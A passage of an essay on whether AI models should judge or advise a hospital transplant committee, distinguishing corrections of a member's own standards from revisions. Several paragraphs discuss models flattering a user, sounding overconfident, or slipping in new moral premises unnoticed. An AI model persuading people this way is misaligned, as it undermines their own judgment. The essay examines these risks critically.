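So far the model has been the judge, and a slip has meant a departure from its own settled view. A hospital could use a model this way, or have it advise a committee member who still gives the verdict. When the model is an adviser, its advice corrects the member only if the member's own standards support the change.

Suppose the member's standards yield a score of 62 for a patient with two children, and the member's actual scores of 64 and 55 have an average squared error of 26.5, as before. A model that gives no points for children might score the same patient 52 every time. It makes no errors by its own standards, but its squared error by the member's standards is 10², or 100. Replacing the member with a perfectly steady model brings the scores closer to the member's standards only if the model scores the patient within about five points of 62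 (the square root of 26.5 is 5.1).

An adviser could avoid this by working from the member's standards, but it would first have to know them, and the member may be unable to state them all. Inferring them from past scores would raise the same difficulties as fitted formulas. Only 13 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested whether people can steer a model towards a chosen moral outlook, so it is unclear how well a model would keep to someone else's weights over a few hundred files.

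Siding with the narrator is different from respecting the narrator's standards, though the two can look alike. Suppose a member writes that a 74-year-old patient has few years to gain, but the patient's age in the file is 47. An agreeable adviser will discuss the few years, while a useful one will point out the error, because the member's standards call for the right age even though the member hasn't asked about it.

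The member's approval after a conversation with a model is also weaker evidence of a correction than approval after a night's sleep. The member might accept a new score because it fits what they already cared about, or because the model sounded sure. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even that of the *New York Times* ethics column. Training can also make answers more forceful without making them better. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a model's answers, the answers came to use "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "even if" less often.

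### Seven claimed advantages

People who want AI models to judge or advise cite several advantages, which differ in kind depending on whose standards apply.

| Claimed advantage | By the model's own standards | By the standards of the person it advises |
|---|---|---|
| No fatigue | Nothing to correct | Self-endorsed correction |
| Steadiness | Self-endorsed correction, where the model achieves it | Self-endorsed correction, if the model applies the person's standards |
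| Factual knowledge | Self-endorsed correction | Self-endorsed correction, unless the person thinks the fact shouldn't count |
| Capacity to weigh many factors | Self-endorsed correction, if its weights are settled | Mixed |
| Finding inconsistencies | Mixed | Mixed |
| New arguments | Mixed | Mixed |
| Different weights | No change | Revision of standards |

The first two advantages are the clearest corrections, but they may matter little. A judge that never tires avoids an error that seems to be small in people anyway, and models have inconsistencies of their own. Steadiness may be a real gain for a hospital, but only if the hospital asks each question in several forms and averages the answers.

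The facts a model supplies probably matter more. Information about how long transplanted kidneys last in patients with a certain illness can change a score a good deal, and nearly every committee member would accept the change. The exceptions are people like the member who refuses to read about a patient's criminal record. If the model gets a fact wrong, a member's standards don't support the new score.

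Capacity is a mixed case because, like the ten-factor score sheet, it could set weights that the member had left open. With a model, the member may not even notice that the model or its operator has set a weight.

Finding inconsistencies is a good task for an AI adviser. A model could search a year of scores and find that the member forgave one patient's missed appointments but not another's. The member would want to know, but if their standards don't favour either way of resolving the inconsistency, a model that recommends one is adding a standard. *Limitations of Computational Morality* goes further and calls the attempt to understand ethics computationally through reflective equilibrium "misguided" unless it comes with an analysis of the moral concepts involved. That seems too strong if the model only lists inconsistencies, but it is a fair warning if the model also resolves them.

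New arguments, like debunking arguments, differ in whether the member already holds their moral premises. A model might point out that the member's view about luck, which they apply to inherited illness, also applies to patients who live far from the hospital. Accepting that would be a correction. If an argument needs a premise the member doesn't already hold, such as that all years of life are equally valuable, accepting it would be a revision. A fluent model can supply the missing premise so smoothly that the member doesn't notice it is new.

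Different weights are an advantage only to someone who already thinks those weights are better. Nothing has changed by the model's own standards, and the new verdicts reflect someone else's standards rather than the member's.

### Which kind predominates

One advantage may change many more verdicts than another, so counting rows can mislead. The case for revisions is strongest when a model replaces the person. On the forum stories, pairs of models agreed on only 70.8% of verdicts on average. Individual models disagreed with themselves much less often, and this inconsistency could account for well under half of the disagreement between models. The rest must come from different standards or from slips that each model makes regularly. Switching a hospital from one model to another would therefore change more verdicts than making either model perfectly steady could. Replacing a committee member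 with a model may well have a similar effect.

People sometimes prefer the way a model weighs the relevant features of a dilemma, too. Kilov and colleagues found that, on the published dilemmas, ordinary people rated GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better at this than other ordinary people. That would be evidence that the models have better standards, not just that they apply standards better. But on the new cases, no model was rated better than people and two were rated worse, so the preference may have depended on the dilemmas being familiar.

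Changing many verdicts doesn't necessarily improve them, however. Showing that a model's weights are better than the member's requires moral premises that the member may reject and that none of these experiments can supply. The model needs no such premises to correct an age, add up factors whose weights the member has settled, or point out a forgotten case. The gains that a hospital can establish without first settling a moral dispute are therefore mainly self-endorsed corrections, and it is most likely to get them by using the model as an adviser. That conclusion rests more on models' obvious abilities, such as reading a long file quickly, than on experiments, since most researchers have tested models as judges and not as advisers who work from another person's standards.

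The opposing case is harder to answer when it concerns what models might do in future. Twain's neighbours most needed to revise their standards, and an adviser that corrected only their slips would have helped them return Jim to Miss Watson. A model that could find an argument against slavery that they would have listened to would have helped them more than any number of corrected ages. None of these experiments tested whether a model can find such an argument, or how its users could tell it from one that merely persuades them.
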